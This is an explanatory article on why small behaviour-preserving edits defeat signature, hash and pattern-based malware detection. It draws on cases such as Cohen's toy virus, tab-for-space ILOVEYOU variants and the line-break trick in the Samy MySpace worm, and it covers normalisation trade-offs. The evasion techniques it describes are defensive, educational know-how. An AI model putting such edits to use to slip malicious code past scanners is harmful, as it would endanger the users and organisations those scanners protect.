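# Why small code changes defeat signature-based detection, and what this means for learned detectors

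## Malicious code and the detectors that look for it

Malicious code, or malware, is software that an attacker uses to damage a computer, steal from it or take control of it. Antivirus programs try to recognise malware and stop it. The first ones appeared in the late 1980s. They searched files for exact sequences of bytes that occurred in known viruses, according to *Defenses Against Malware*, a set of Rutgers course notes. Fred Cohen, the doctoral student who gave computer viruses their first formal treatment, had already published a toy example that showed the weakness of this method.

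Cohen (1984), in *Cure of Computer Viruses*, described a virus called V and a scanner that replaces the computer's normal command for running programs. The scanner reads a program's first line. If that line is 1234567, it prints a warning and refuses to run the program; otherwise the program runs. This stops V every time. But Cohen pointed out that an attacker who knows about the scanner can replace V with a virus V′ whose first line is 123456. The scanner finds no match, so V′ runs.

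*Computer Viruses* (Cohen, 1987), the journal version of the same work, gives V in full. The number in its first line is only a marker that keeps the virus from infecting the same file twice. Any other number would work, provided the virus checks for the same number that it writes. A separate routine does the damage, and Cohen left its contents open.

The line 1234567 serves as a signature, a stored description of known malicious code that a scanner compares files against. The payload is the part of an attack that does the harm. In V it is the damage routine, but in other attacks it can be a script, a whole program or a crafted input. Swapping one marker for another is a behaviour-preserving edit (called "semantics-preserving" in the research literature), which changes a program's text or bytes but not what the program does. V′ is a variant of V, a version produced by such edits.

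It is tempting to reply that nobody would choose so poor a signature. True enough, and real analysts look for bytes that are harder to do without. But every signature refers to something in the file, and the attacker can always ask whether the program needs that something. Cohen put the point in both directions: some scheme can detect any particular virus, and some virus can get round any particular scheme. (Cohen also proved that no program can separate viruses from everything else without error, which is a stronger claim and needs a different argument.)

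### Flaws, exploits and programs that need neither

The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), a group at Carnegie Mellon University that handles reports of security weaknesses, distinguishes between the weakness in a system, the code that takes advantage of it, and the malicious program that ends up on the machine. Accounts of computer attacks often confuse the three. CERT/CC's *Vulnerability* defines a vulnerability, or flaw, as a set of conditions or behaviours that allows someone to violate a security policy. Such a flaw can come from a programming mistake, a careless setting, a design decision, or an unplanned interaction between two systems. CERT/CC's *Exploits, Malware, and Incidents* defines an exploit as software that uses a vulnerability to achieve some effect, which may be only to demonstrate that the vulnerability exists.

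Suppose a web form has room for a twenty-letter name but doesn't check the length, so a longer name crashes the page. The missing check is the flaw. The overlong name is the exploit, which is an input rather than a program in the ordinary sense. If a worse flaw of this kind let an attacker run software on the server, that software would be the malicious program. The attacker could replace that program without changing the exploit, or deliver the same program through a different flaw.

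CERT/CC notes that some malware exploits software bugs and some does not. In their *Guide to Malware Incident Prevention and Handling for Desktops and Laptops* (2013), written for the US standards agency NIST, Murugiah Souppaya and Karen Scarfone describe network worms, which spread by themselves through a vulnerability in a network service, and Trojan horses, which look harmless but conceal a malicious purpose. They also describe an attack that combines deception with a software flaw. An email tricks someone into visiting a website, the website exploits a flaw in the visitor's operating system to install a Trojan horse, and the Trojan horse installs further tools, such as a program that records keystrokes.

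Cohen's own trials are the clearest example of malware that needed no bug. *Experiments with Computer Viruses* (Cohen, 1984) describes how he put a virus in a new program for displaying Unix file structures and announced the program on the system's bulletin board. He had the administrators' permission, the virus did no damage, and he deliberately avoided relying on implementation mistakes. Users ran the program because it looked useful, and even people who knew about the experiment were infected. In each of five attacks, the virus gained every right on the system within an hour, and the fastest took less than five minutes.

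Whether this attack exploited a flaw depends on how broadly "flaw" is defined. Cohen blamed the security policy, which let users share programs freely and let each program act with the full authority of whoever ran it. A design decision like that could be a vulnerability under CERT/CC's definition. But the experiment involved no defect that a programmer could repair without affecting the system's ordinary uses.

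Attackers still get people to run malicious code for them. Microsoft's *Think before you ClickFix* (2025) describes web pages that persuade visitors to execute a harmful command themselves, a human step that can get the attack past automated defences. Attackers also exploit software directly. Microsoft's incident responders found that 23% of the intrusions they investigated between July 2025 and June 2026 began with phishing, the use of deceptive messages, and 24% began with exploits against internet-facing applications, according to Help Net Security's *AI is giving attackers a head start, Microsoft warns* (2026). The phishing figure includes more than people running malware, since many phishing messages are meant to steal passwords. Still, neither repairing every software bug nor recognising every malicious file would be enough to stop all these intrusions.

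### Reading a program and watching it run

A detector can classify a program from its file alone (static analysis) or from what it does when it runs (dynamic analysis). Cohen made the same distinction in 1984 between detection by appearance and detection by behaviour.

To check a harmless script that renames 300 holiday photographs by date, a static detector would examine its commands, variable names and strings. A dynamic detector would run the script and record the 300 renamed files. If the script's owner changed every variable name, the static detector would examine different text, but the dynamic detector would record the same renamings.

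Static analysis covers more than signatures. The Rutgers notes describe scanners that check whether a file has a normal structure, whether parts of it are encrypted, and which operating-system functions it calls. Each suspicious trait adds points, and the scanner raises an alarm if the total exceeds a threshold. This method can catch a program that no analyst has seen before, but it can also flag a harmless one. Software publishers use packers, tools that compress a program or disguise its code, to save space or discourage copying, and malware authors use the same tools to change how their files look.

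Dynamic analysis usually takes place in a sandbox, an isolated machine on which a program can do no lasting damage. The sandbox logs the files the program creates or deletes, the network connections it attempts and the other programs it starts. Disguising the code is much less effective here, because a program that steals keystrokes must capture them at some point, however it is written. But the log covers only one run. Some malware checks for signs of a test machine and does nothing harmful if it finds them, and some stays inactive until hours have passed or a person has clicked through several windows.

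Behaviour is ambiguous too. Ransomware, which encrypts a victim's files and demands payment, renames many files in a short time and makes their contents look random. Backup programs do the same when they compress files, as *The real reason why malware detection is hard—and underestimated* (2022), an article from the German antivirus company G DATA, points out. Cohen gave the example of a compiler, the tool that turns source code into a runnable program. A compiler can compile a new version of itself, which makes it a virus by Cohen's definition. The defender has to decide which uses of an ordinary service are legitimate, and cannot determine that from the log.

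Current products therefore combine several methods. The Rutgers notes describe an arrangement in which the product allows files from trusted publishers immediately, blocks files that match a signature, and runs closer static checks on everything else, sending suspicious files to a sandbox. It also monitors programs that are already running. Many products add learned detectors, which are classifiers whose decision rule is fitted to labelled examples rather than written by an analyst. G DATA has had one since 2018. If a malicious file doesn't match any signature, one of these other methods may still catch it.

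People who experiment with small edits often upload the altered file to VirusTotal, a website that runs submitted files through dozens of scanning engines, and count how many still flag it. G DATA calls this method flawed because the engines there have only a fraction of the full products' abilities and rely mostly on patterns and blocklists (lists of what to refuse). G DATA sells antivirus software and has an interest in saying so, but VirusTotal gives the same warning. A falling count is decent evidence that an edit evades signatures, but only weak evidence that the file would get past the full products on a protected computer.

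### The cost of false alarms

Two numbers describe how well a detector sorts files. The detection rate is the share of malicious files it flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of harmless files it flags. These rates have different denominators, which has consequences that people often misjudge.

If a detector with a detection rate of 95% and a false-positive rate of 1% scanned 1,000,000 files, of which 100 were malicious, it would flag 95 of the malicious files and 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless ones. Fewer than one in a hundred of its 10,094 alarms would be for malicious files.

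In general, if *p* is the share of files that are malicious, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false-positive rate, the share of alarms that are true is

*dp* / (*dp* + *f*(1 − *p*)).

When *p* is tiny, the second term in the denominator is much larger than the first unless *f* is also tiny. The table shows this calculation for several hypothetical detectors, each checking a million files.

| Malicious files | Detection rate | False-positive rate | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are true |
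|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 95% | 1% | 95 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| 100 | 100% | 1% | 100 | 9,999 | 1.0% |
| 100 | 95% | 0.001% | 95 | 10 | 90% |
| 100 | 50% | 0.001% | 50 | 10 | 83% |
| 500,000 | 95% | 1% | 475,000 | 5,000 | 99% |

Perfect detection barely improves the result in the first row, while a lower false-positive rate improves it greatly, even if the detector misses half the malware. The last row shows how a laboratory test can mislead. The detector that was useless in the first row looks excellent when tested on equal numbers of harmless and malicious files. Neglecting the true proportions is called the base-rate fallacy, and it is common among specialists. G DATA cites a review of thirty papers on machine learning in security, eleven of which contained the fallacy.

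The G DATA article was written by someone who had run into this problem himself. For a 2014 master's thesis, he built a detector that looked for structural oddities in files and tested it on 49,814 harmless files and 103,275 malicious ones. At one setting, it caught 98.47% of the malware but wrongly flagged 8.81% of the harmless files. When he reduced false alarms as far as he could, to 0.17%, detection fell to 37.80%. Ange Albertini, who then worked for the antivirus company Avira, had told him that the acceptable false-positive rate was zero. On the million files above, even the 0.17% setting would have produced about 1,700 false alarms and 38 correct ones.

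Antivirus software needs a false-positive rate close to zero. A Windows system folder holds roughly 500,000 files, so a rate of 5% would flag 25,000 of them as malicious. G DATA puts the tolerable rate below 0.001%, or one harmless file in 100,000, because antivirus products act without asking the user, and a mistake can disable a computer or stop a production line. Combining detection methods does not help much with false positives, because when one layer blocks a harmless file, the product has usually blocked it. It helps more with missed malware, which another layer may catch. A layer that finds only a fifth of all malware can therefore still be useful if it doesn't block harmless files.

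Signatures have survived because they rarely flag harmless programs, scanning is fast, and a match identifies the malware. A harmless program will hardly ever contain, by accident, a long sequence of bytes that an analyst chose because it seemed unique to one piece of malware, though this has happened on rare occasions, according to the Rutgers notes. But coverage is limited because an analyst must obtain a sample of the malware before anyone can write a signature for it. Souppaya and Scarfone warned in 2013 that controls based largely on signatures could not keep up with attackers who sent each victim a different version.

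Signatures have a low rate of false alarms and poor coverage because each one matches only a narrow range of programs. If Cohen's scanner refused every program whose first line is a number, it would stop V′ as well as V, but it would also stop any harmless program that begins with a number. Every detector makes some trade-off between coverage and false alarms, whether an analyst wrote its rule or a computer fitted it to examples. For each detector, the question is which changes to a program leave the verdict the same and which make a known program look new.

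## Why any change to a file defeats a hash

The narrowest kind of signature is a hash, which identifies one exact file. It is a short, fixed-length fingerprint computed from all the file's bytes. If an attacker changes any one of those bytes, the hash will almost certainly change.

### From a file to a verdict

Security teams mostly use SHA-256, a public standard that produces a 256-bit output whatever the size of the input. SHA-256 pads the file's bytes to a whole number of 64-byte blocks and mixes each block in turn into a running 256-bit value. Each block goes through 64 rounds of shifting, adding and combining bits. The value after the last block is the hash, which people usually write as 64 hexadecimal digits (0 to 9 and a to f, each standing for four bits).

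The scanner then looks for that value in a blocklist, a list of hashes of known malicious files. If the value is on the list, the scanner blocks the file. Otherwise, another method has to determine whether the file is malicious. VirusTotal also starts with a hash lookup. According to *Enhancing Malware Fingerprinting through Analysis of Evasive Techniques* (Abuadbba, Lamont and colleagues, 2025), the site first checks whether it has a record for the file's SHA-256 value, and passes the file to its antivirus engines only if it does not.

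Renaming a file or moving it to another folder doesn't change its hash, because the name and location are not part of the contents. But cryptographers design hashes so that flipping one bit of the contents flips each bit of the hash with a probability of about one half. For SHA-256, that means 128 bits change on average, with a standard deviation of 8. The table shows how adding a full stop to a sentence changes its hash.

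| Contents of the file | SHA-256 hash |
|---|---|
| The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog | d7a8fbb307d7809469ca9abcb0082e4f8d5651e46d3cdb762d02d0bf37c9e592 |
| The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog. | ef537f25c895bfa782526529a9b63d97aa631564d5d789c2b765448c8635fb6c |

The two hashes differ in 136 of their 256 bits. Only the fortieth of their 64 hexadecimal digits matches, while about four would match by chance. Adding a space at the end of the file would change the hash just as much, and a reader would not see the space.

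Cryptographers wanted similar files to have unrelated hashes to prevent forgery. Otherwise, a forger could alter a contract step by step and see its hash get closer to that of the genuine one. But the same property means that a blocklist lookup can't recognize a file that differs even slightly from a listed one. OPSWAT's *Why can small file changes bypass the Antivirus detection?*, a help page from a company that sells multi-engine scanning, explains that adding one space is enough to break the match, and that many basic engines still depend heavily on hashes.

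### How many versions a blocklist would need

If the script that renames holiday photographs has 100 lines and its language ignores spaces at the end of a line, each line can end with or without a space. That allows 2^100 versions of the script, or about 1.3 × 10^30, and they all rename the photographs in the same way. The chance that any two of them share a SHA-256 hash is roughly 1 in 10^17, so a blocklist would need a separate entry for each version. At 500,000 new entries a day, listing them all would take about 7 × 10^21 years.

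An attacker needs at most a handful of these versions, so the total makes the problem look somewhat bigger than it is. The practical problem is that the defender has to do much more work than the attacker. Each time the attacker adds a space, the defender has to obtain the new file, decide that it is malicious and send its hash to every protected computer, and the attacker can add another space before that is done.

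A defender could strip the trailing spaces before hashing, which would give all 2^100 versions the same hash. But the script's author could still change the comments, the variable names or the order of lines that don't depend on each other, and could automate these edits.

### How long a hash stays useful

The 2015 edition of Verizon's annual data breach report found that 70 to 90% of malware samples were unique to a single organisation, according to *2015 Verizon Data Breach Investigations Report (DBIR)*, a commentary by Unit 42, the research team of Palo Alto Networks, which had contributed data. Samples counted as different if they differed by even one byte, so a copy with one extra space would be a new sample. Dark Reading's *Verizon DBIR* adds that the report covered 170 million malware events, and that four out of five variants lasted no longer than a week.

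Verizon's *2016 Data Breach Investigations Report* compared 40 million malware records from several contributors. The records contained almost 3.8 million different hashes. About 20,000 of these (roughly 0.5%) appeared at more than one organisation. In one of the larger datasets, 99% of hashes had a lifespan of 58 seconds or less.

Verizon measured the time between the first and last sighting of a hash. Most of the malware appeared only once and so had a lifespan of zero, and the 58-second figure mainly describes those files. It also counts every hash equally, however often it appeared. Forty million records spread over 3.8 million hashes is about ten records per hash, which suggests that a minority of files appeared repeatedly. A blocklist could miss nearly all the distinct files and still stop a fair number of those repeats.

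These reports are a decade old. Acronis, a Swiss backup and security company, has published newer figures for the average lifetime of a malware sample, meaning the time until Acronis products stop encountering it. The average was 2.3 days in June 2022 and 2.1 days in May 2023, according to MSSP Alert's *Email Cyberattacks Spiked Nearly 500% in First Half of 2023, Acronis Reports*. Digitalisation World's *293% surge in email attacks* gives 2.3 days for early 2024, and Pender (2025), in *Acronis Cyberthreats Report H1 2025*, gives 1.4 days for May 2025. These averages don't show that malware now lasts longer than Verizon's 58 seconds, because a few long-lived files can raise an average substantially. In the 2023 data, 73% of samples appeared only once across all Acronis customers.

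In the largest recent measurement, Abuadbba and colleagues collected about 4.2 million VirusTotal reports on Windows program files from spring 2022 and spring 2023. They split the reports into four equal groups, each covering a little over three weeks. Within each group, only 16 to 18.5% of the files repeated a hash already in the group. When they compared parts of the files, including the import list, which names the outside functions that a program calls, 82 to 84% were repeats.

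The gap suggests that many files were altered copies of others, but it overstates how many. VirusTotal's engines classified 34 to 42% of the files as harmless. Also, two programs can have the same import list without being related. For example, nearly all ordinary programs for Microsoft's .NET platform import the same single function, whatever they do.

The evidence from particular clusters is more convincing. One cluster contained 10,295 files of spyware that steals banking credentials. The files had identical import lists, and almost all of them had the same main blocks of code, yet only 0.4% repeated a hash. They differed mostly in how they were packaged. A Windows program file consists of named sections, and these files had between 10 and 50, many filled with a single repeated byte. The section names looked random, and the same section loaded at different memory addresses in different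 files. Not all attackers vary their files this much. In a cluster of 31,747 ransomware files, 77.7% repeated a hash.

### What half a million files a day means

The 500,000 daily entries in the calculation above match a real count. *The number of the year* (2025), from the Russian antivirus company Kaspersky, reports that the company's systems detected an average of 500,000 malicious files a day between November 2024 and October 2025, 7% more than a year earlier. Kaspersky does not specify whether these files were all different or how many were new. The count leaves out whatever Kaspersky's products and systems missed, and it doesn't mean that people write half a million new malicious programs every day.

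Other counts are lower. The German testing laboratory AV-TEST recorded 289,530 new samples a day in the last quarter of 2024, up from 162,430 a year before, according to Acronis. The two companies' counts cover different periods and draw on different sources of files, so comparing them can't show which company has better coverage.

These files come from a much smaller number of programs. *EMBER2024* (Joyce, Zak and colleagues, 2025) describes a public collection of files for testing malware detectors, gathered from VirusTotal over 64 weeks. The researchers could assign 1,356,182 of the malicious files to a total of 6,787 families, or groups of related malware. The twelve largest families accounted for 34% of all the malicious files, even though the researchers had removed near-duplicates within each week. Acronis (2026) likewise attributes the high numbers of submitted samples in 2025 less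 to novelty than to easy repacking, malware for hire and wide distribution. For example, anyone can get the remote-control program AsyncRAT, so people constantly recompile it, and each recompiled copy adds to the count.

### What exact matching is still good for

Hash matching takes little time or storage. A scanner reads the file once and does one lookup, which takes about as long in an indexed list of a billion entries as in one of a thousand. Each SHA-256 value occupies 32 bytes, so even 500,000 new entries a day would add only 16 megabytes. A defender can use hashes to filter out known files and save the slower methods for the rest.

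A harmless file also has a negligible chance of sharing a SHA-256 hash with a malicious one, so false alarms come almost entirely from people putting the wrong hash on the list. Older algorithms such as MD5 and SHA-1 are less trustworthy, because researchers have built pairs of different files that share a hash with each.

That certainty makes hashes useful as evidence. An investigator who finds a malicious file on one computer can search ten thousand others for the same hash, or send the hash to another company to confirm that both are discussing the same file, without sending the malware. *Learning When to Say Goodbye* (2023) notes that people typically share several hashes for a piece of malware or its variants. In one company's records of shared threat data, it reports, an MD5 hash came with the matching SHA-256 hash 46% of the time.

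Signatures still catch some malware despite these short lifetimes. WatchGuard, which sells network security products, found that 23% of the malware it detected in 2025 had evaded signatures, so signatures matched the other 77%. That 77% includes matches on patterns that cover only part of a file, and both percentages exclude malware that WatchGuard never detected.

### Turning the list around

An allowlist permits only the files on it, so the sensitivity of a hash helps the defender. Adding a space to a malicious script does not get it past the allowlist, because neither the old version nor the new one is listed. If an attacker inserts malicious code into an approved program, the program's hash changes and the allowlist blocks it. The defender has to list only the programs that the organisation uses, so the 2^100 versions of the script no longer matter.

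That list is finite, but it can be a nuisance to maintain. Someone has to record every approved program and the files it loads, including the many thousands that belong to Windows itself. Every software update, including urgent security fixes, changes hashes, so someone has to add the new ones to the list before the update reaches the computers. An employee who writes a ten-line script needs approval for it, and needs approval again after fixing a typo. This is tolerable on a cash machine that runs the same few programs for years, but close to unworkable on a programmer's laptop, which produces new executable files all day.

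Many organisations reduce the work by approving publishers, so that any file with a valid digital signature from a trusted company may run. (A digital signature is cryptographic proof of who issued a file and is unrelated to malware signatures.) Updates can then run without a new entry, but the organisation has to trust everything the publisher signs and trust the publisher to protect its signing key from theft.

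An allowlist also doesn't stop attackers from misusing approved programs. PowerShell, Microsoft's tool for running commands and scripts on Windows, was the legitimate application that attackers abused most in every month that Acronis observed in 2025. Approving its hash does little good unless the defender also controls which scripts it may run. Attackers can also exploit an unpatched flaw in an approved program while it runs in memory. The program's hash stays the same because the file on disk doesn't change.

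### Fingerprints that allow for small changes

A similarity digest, also called a fuzzy hash, deliberately avoids the scrambling so that similar files get similar values. Two well-known examples are ssdeep and TLSH (Trend Micro Locality Sensitive Hash).

ssdeep cuts a file into pieces and computes one character for each piece. It chooses the cutting points from the bytes around them rather than at fixed distances, so an inserted word lengthens one piece without shifting all the later boundaries. Most of the resulting string stays the same, and ssdeep scores two strings from 0 to 100 according to how alike they are.

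TLSH slides a five-byte window along the file, takes combinations of three bytes from each position, and counts them in 128 buckets. The digest records which quarter of the counts each bucket falls in, along with summary information such as the file's approximate length. An extra space affects only the few windows that contain it, so it rarely moves a bucket to a different quarter. Comparing two digests gives a distance, where 0 means the digests are the same and larger numbers mean the files are less similar.

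The GoldMax malware first appeared on VirusTotal in September 2020 and returned in June 2021 with a new hash. Abuadbba and colleagues cite Microsoft's finding that fuzzy hashing matched the two versions where a cryptographic hash could not. In their own survey, TLSH raised the share of repeated files only to between 17.9 and 20.7%. That figure may understate the benefit of fuzzy hashing, because they appear to have counted only identical digests, which leaves out the near matches that TLSH was built to find.

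Any use of near matches needs a cut-off. Joyce and colleagues treated two files as near-duplicates if their TLSH distance was 30 or less. They chose that threshold because an evaluation by TLSH's designers had found a false-positive rate of 0.00181% there. That is nearly twice the 0.001% of harmless files that G DATA would tolerate in an antivirus product. In practice the gap would be much wider, because the TLSH rate applies to each comparison between two files, and a scanner would compare each file with a whole list. If a blocklist held a million digests, and harmless files behaved like the unrelated pairs in the evaluation, each harmless file would produce

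1,000,000 × 0.0000181 ≈ 18

false matches on average. Real false matches would probably bunch together, with some files producing hundreds and many producing none, but the rate would still be far too high for blocking files automatically. Joyce and colleagues were removing duplicates from a collection, where a false match costs one discarded file. An analyst looking for relatives of a known sample can live with some false matches too, because a person will check the results.

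Some edits still change a file too much for a fuzzy hash to match it. If the trailing spaces from the earlier example fall on every line, nearly every piece that ssdeep hashes contains a change, and ssdeep gives a score of 0 unless the two hash strings share a run of seven characters. TLSH handles scattered edits better, but a large amount of filler changes both the length it records and the balance of its buckets. Recompiling a program with different settings can alter much of its machine code. Packing changes even more, because compressing or encrypting a program replaces almost all of its visible bytes. Two packed files may resemble each other mainly because they contain the same unpacking code.

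## Why added spaces and line breaks defeat pattern matching

A byte pattern describes only part of a file, so it still matches when the rest changes. If someone adds a full stop to a comment in the photograph script, the script's hash changes, but a scanner that searches for one particular command still finds it. The match fails when an edit changes the bytes that the pattern describes. Most programming languages allow extra spaces, tabs or line breaks almost anywhere, including within those bytes.

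### How an analyst makes a pattern

Bontchev (1992) wrote in *Possible Virus Attacks Against Integrity Programs and How to Prevent Them* that a good pattern has to occur in every copy of a virus and be unlikely to occur in any legitimate program. An analyst can often find one quickly, without working out in detail how the virus operates. But it was easy to modify a virus so that a particular scanner missed it, and Bontchev wrote that many would-be virus writers were doing so. He thought scanners could even be held partly responsible for the number of variants.

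A pattern's length largely determines how often it turns up by accident. In random data, a pattern of *k* bytes matches at any given position with probability 1/256^*k*, so a file of *n* bytes contains about

*n* / 256^*k*

chance matches. For a four-byte pattern and a one-megabyte file, that is about 1 in 4,300, which is far worse than the 1 in 100,000 that G DATA would tolerate. For an eight-byte pattern it is about 1 in 18 trillion. Analysts need that margin, because a modern antivirus database holds millions of patterns, as the Rutgers notes point out, and each one could match a harmless file. Real files aren't random, either. A long run of zeros is a useless pattern at any length, since so many programs contain one.

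The free antivirus engine ClamAV stores its patterns as hexadecimal numbers, two digits per byte. If the photograph script contains the command "rename photo", the pattern for that command is 72 65 6e 61 6d 65 20 70 68 6f 74 6f, where 20 is the space. A tab is 09, so replacing the space with a tab breaks the match.

An analyst who expects added spaces or line breaks can loosen the pattern. ClamAV's *Body-based Signature Content Format* lists variable-length gaps, sets of alternatives, and wildcards that match any single byte. The table compares the exact pattern with two looser ones, one that replaces the space with a wildcard byte and one that replaces it with a gap.

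| Text in the file | Exact pattern | One wildcard byte | Gap of 1 to 4 bytes |
|---|---|---|---|
| "rename photo" with one space | match | match | match |
| the same words with a tab between them | no match | match | match |
| with two spaces | no match | no match | match |
| with five spaces | no match | no match | no match |
| "rename my photo" | no match | no match | match |
| "rename photo" with one space, in a script with new comments elsewhere | match | match | match |

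The gap handles more spacing than the single wildcard, but it also matches "rename my photo", which might appear on any help page. A wider gap would handle five spaces but also match more ordinary sentences.

Combining several patterns lets an analyst use weaker ones. YARA is a tool for writing such combinations as readable rules. A rule lists strings and states a condition, for example that a file must be smaller than 200 kilobytes and contain two of three strings. VirusTotal, which develops YARA, scans billions of files with tens of thousands of rules in the newer version, YARA-X, according to its *yara-x 1.19.0*. VirusTotal's *YARA-X 1.0.0* (2025) reports that about 99% of existing rules worked in YARA-X without changes.

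The rule's condition determines how many edits an attacker has to make. If the rule requires all three strings, changing any one of them defeats it. If any one string is enough, the attacker has to change all three, but a harmless file that contains just one will also match. A blog post by Talos, Cisco's security research group, describes a compromise for a worm that disabled antivirus products and mailed itself to the victim's contacts. The signature requires the code that sends the mail and at least one of four fragments that attack an antivirus product, so it still matches a variant that attacks only one product. Older versions of ClamAV needed a separate signature for each case.

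Some conditions make a rule depend on bytes outside its strings. For example, a YARA rule can require a string to begin at the hundredth byte of a file. Adding a comment at the top of the file moves the string and breaks the match, even though the string is unchanged.

Keeping the patterns secret offers only limited protection. Christodorescu and Jha (2004), in *Testing Malware Detectors*, recovered the signatures that three commercial scanners used for various pieces of malware. They did this without access to the scanners' workings, by giving the scanners edited copies of known malware and recording which copies they still flagged.

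### Tabs, spaces and subject lines in the ILOVEYOU outbreak

The ILOVEYOU worm, also called Love Letter, spread around the world by email on 4 May 2000. It arrived in a message with the subject line ILOVEYOU, as an attached program written in VBScript, a Microsoft scripting language that the computer runs directly from its source text. When someone opened the attachment, the worm overwrote files and mailed itself to every entry in the victim's Outlook address books. By 8 May, CERT/CC (2000) had received reports of more than 500,000 affected systems.

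Administrators exchanged advice on Bugtraq, a security mailing list that Elias Levy moderated. On the first morning, Levy re-sent his own warning because some sites were discarding every message with the subject ILOVEYOU. *Re: IL0VEY0U worm* (Levy, 2000) spelled ILOVEYOU with zeros in place of the letter O. Paul Rogers, who worked for a British security company, wrote I_LOVE_YOU in his warning because his company's mail filter would otherwise have stopped it. Edits of two or three characters were enough to get these harmless warnings past the filters.

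At 16:35 that afternoon, Levy reported copies of the worm with spaces in place of tabs. The code looked the same on screen and did the same thing, but Levy warned that the change might fool some antivirus products. One of them seemed to be the Solaris version of InterScan, Trend Micro's scanner for mail servers. At 12:37 the next day, Levy reported that Trend Micro had released pattern file 695, with definitions for this variant. The need for new definitions suggests that the old pattern contained at least one tab.

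This change may have been accidental, since some mail programs and text editors automatically convert tabs to spaces. In another case, the worm arrived encoded as text in the body of the message rather than as an attachment, and Levy asked whether a mail server had also changed it by accident on the way.

Levy's post of 4 May came with a program by Dan Stromberg for cleaning infected mailboxes. It removed a message only if the subject was exactly ILOVEYOU and the message contained the worm's opening comment, including the two spaces after the first word. Comments don't affect what a program does, so the worm would have run just as well without this one. Stromberg noted in the code that users less worried about false positives could make the program act on either sign alone.

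Filters that checked only the subject line were even easier to evade. According to IT World Canada, a variant with the subject "fwd: Joke" and an attachment called "Very Funny.vbs" reached some companies that the original had already hit. Levy first reported the attachment's name as "VeryFunny.vbs" and corrected it a day later, though he said the name with the space might belong to a different variant. A filter for the exact name "VeryFunny.vbs" would have missed "Very Funny.vbs".

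CERT/CC published filter rules for several mail servers and warned that its subject-line rules would fail as soon as the subject changed. Administrators could search the body of each message instead, but that took more processing time and might be impractical on a busy server. (Disabling the Windows component that ran such scripts would have stopped all the variants, at the cost of any useful scripts.)

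About thirty variants existed within a week or so of the outbreak, according to Virus Bulletin (2000). In November a CERT summary, which LWN reproduced, described a variant that was still spreading. It had a new subject line and a random attachment name.

Not every old signature failed. One Bugtraq reader reported that Norton AntiVirus stopped the original worm with definitions that were 135 days old, apparently by misidentifying it as an earlier worm, BubbleBoy. Other reports credited Norton's more general heuristics. Either explanation is plausible, because a rule that matches a feature two worms share can catch the later one without an update.

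### A line break in a forbidden word

MySpace, the most popular social network of 2005, let users decorate their profiles with HTML, the language of web pages. To stop them from adding JavaScript, which runs programs in a visitor's browser, it removed the word "javascript" from whatever they submitted, according to a news report that Granneman quotes in *How to get 1 million MySpace friends*.

Livshits and Cui explain in *Spectator* that MySpace's filter did not recognise the word "javascript" when a line break divided it in two. Internet Explorer and some versions of Safari ignored the line break and ran the code. A user called Samy, who had 73 friends, used this to release a worm on 4 October 2005. Anyone who viewed his profile added him as a friend without knowing it, and the code copied itself into the viewer's profile, where it did the same to the next visitor. Within a day, Samy had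 about a million new friends. MySpace had to shut down the site to stop the worm, according to *XSS Worms & Viruses* (2007).

Nobody had seen this worm before, so MySpace could not have had a signature for it. Its filter looked for a string that any such worm would need, which is a much better choice than a subject line or a comment. The filter still failed because the browser recognized the string in a form that the filter missed.

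MySpace could have caught the split word "javascript" by deleting all line breaks before searching, but it would also have altered any harmless profile in which one line ended with "java" and the next began with "script". Livshits and Cui warn that an overly strict filter can keep people from their own data. Their system, Spectator, avoids this problem by ignoring how the code is written. It tags whatever users upload and raises an alarm when the same content has copied itself through too many accounts.

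### Rewriting the text before comparing it

Normalisation means rewriting input into a standard form before comparing it. The scanner rewrites the known malware and each file it checks in the same way, so differences that the rewriting removes cannot affect the result.

The table shows four steps of normalisation applied to one harmless line of JavaScript that calculates the cost of some photographic prints. Each dot stands for a space. The scanner compares the whole line at every stage. Each step keeps the benefits of the steps above it.

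| Form | The line | Edits it newly absorbs | A harmless edit that still breaks the match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw text | `total··=·price*count;··//·cost·of·prints` | none | adding a space at the end |
| Spaces collapsed | `total·=·price*count;·//·cost·of·prints` | longer gaps, tabs in place of spaces, spaces at the end | rewording the comment |
| Comments removed | `total·=·price*count;` | adding, changing or deleting comments | renaming `count` to `copies` |
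| Names standardised | `n001=n002*n003;` | new variable names, spaces around symbols | putting brackets around `price*count` |
| Syntax tree | assign(n001, multiply(n002, n003)) | unnecessary brackets | multiplying the result by 1 |

A syntax tree records how the parts of a program fit together and leaves out the punctuation that marks this structure in the code. ClamAV does most of the earlier steps. It converts plain text to lower case, and in web pages it also turns tabs and line breaks into spaces, according to ClamAV's guide to file types. In JavaScript, it replaces the names of local variables and functions with labels like n001 and decodes text written as character codes.

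Collapsing spaces takes one quick pass through the file and rarely causes a false match. But a poorly written normaliser will also collapse spaces inside quoted text, where they are part of what the program prints.

Removing comments takes more knowledge of the language. Two slashes begin a comment in JavaScript, but the two slashes in a quoted web address don't, and a normaliser that confuses them deletes real code. If the normaliser turns line breaks into spaces before it removes comments, it can no longer tell where a two-slash comment ends, and it deletes the rest of the program too. Deleting comments adds few false matches, but it also removes evidence. Stromberg's program could not have found the worm's opening comment after this step.

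Standardising names makes false positives a serious concern. Any line that multiplies two variables and stores the result, such as `area = width*height`, also becomes `n001=n002*n003`. The analyst therefore needs a longer stretch of the program as a signature, which gives the attacker more places to make an edit. The normaliser also needs rules for which names to replace. If it relabelled the built-in command that deletes a file, a program that deletes photographs could look the same as one that displays them.

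Building a syntax tree requires a full parser for each language, which must be updated for new versions and handle damaged files. It is also slower than searching text. Harmless programs match each other more often when compared as trees. Two students who independently solve the same simple exercise may well produce identical trees.

An analyst can sometimes get the same result by widening the signature instead of changing the file. YARA's option to ignore case makes "foobar" match all 64 ways of capitalising it. Another option searches for a string XORed with every possible one-byte key. Widening the signature works well for a few hundred possibilities, but not for 2^100.

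### How far to normalise

If *N*(*x*) is the normalised form of a file *x*, and *m* is a known malicious file, the scanner flags *x* when

*N*(*x*) = *N*(*m*).

It catches every variant that *N* maps to the same form as *m* and misses all the others. It also flags any harmless file that *N* maps to that form. (If the signature is a pattern rather than a whole file, the scanner checks whether *N*(*x*) contains the normalised pattern, with the same consequences.)

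When a scanner compares plain hashes, the normalization step *N* leaves each file unchanged, so in practice only exact copies match. If *N* reduced every file to nothing, all files would be identical after normalization, and the scanner would block every harmless program as well as all malware.

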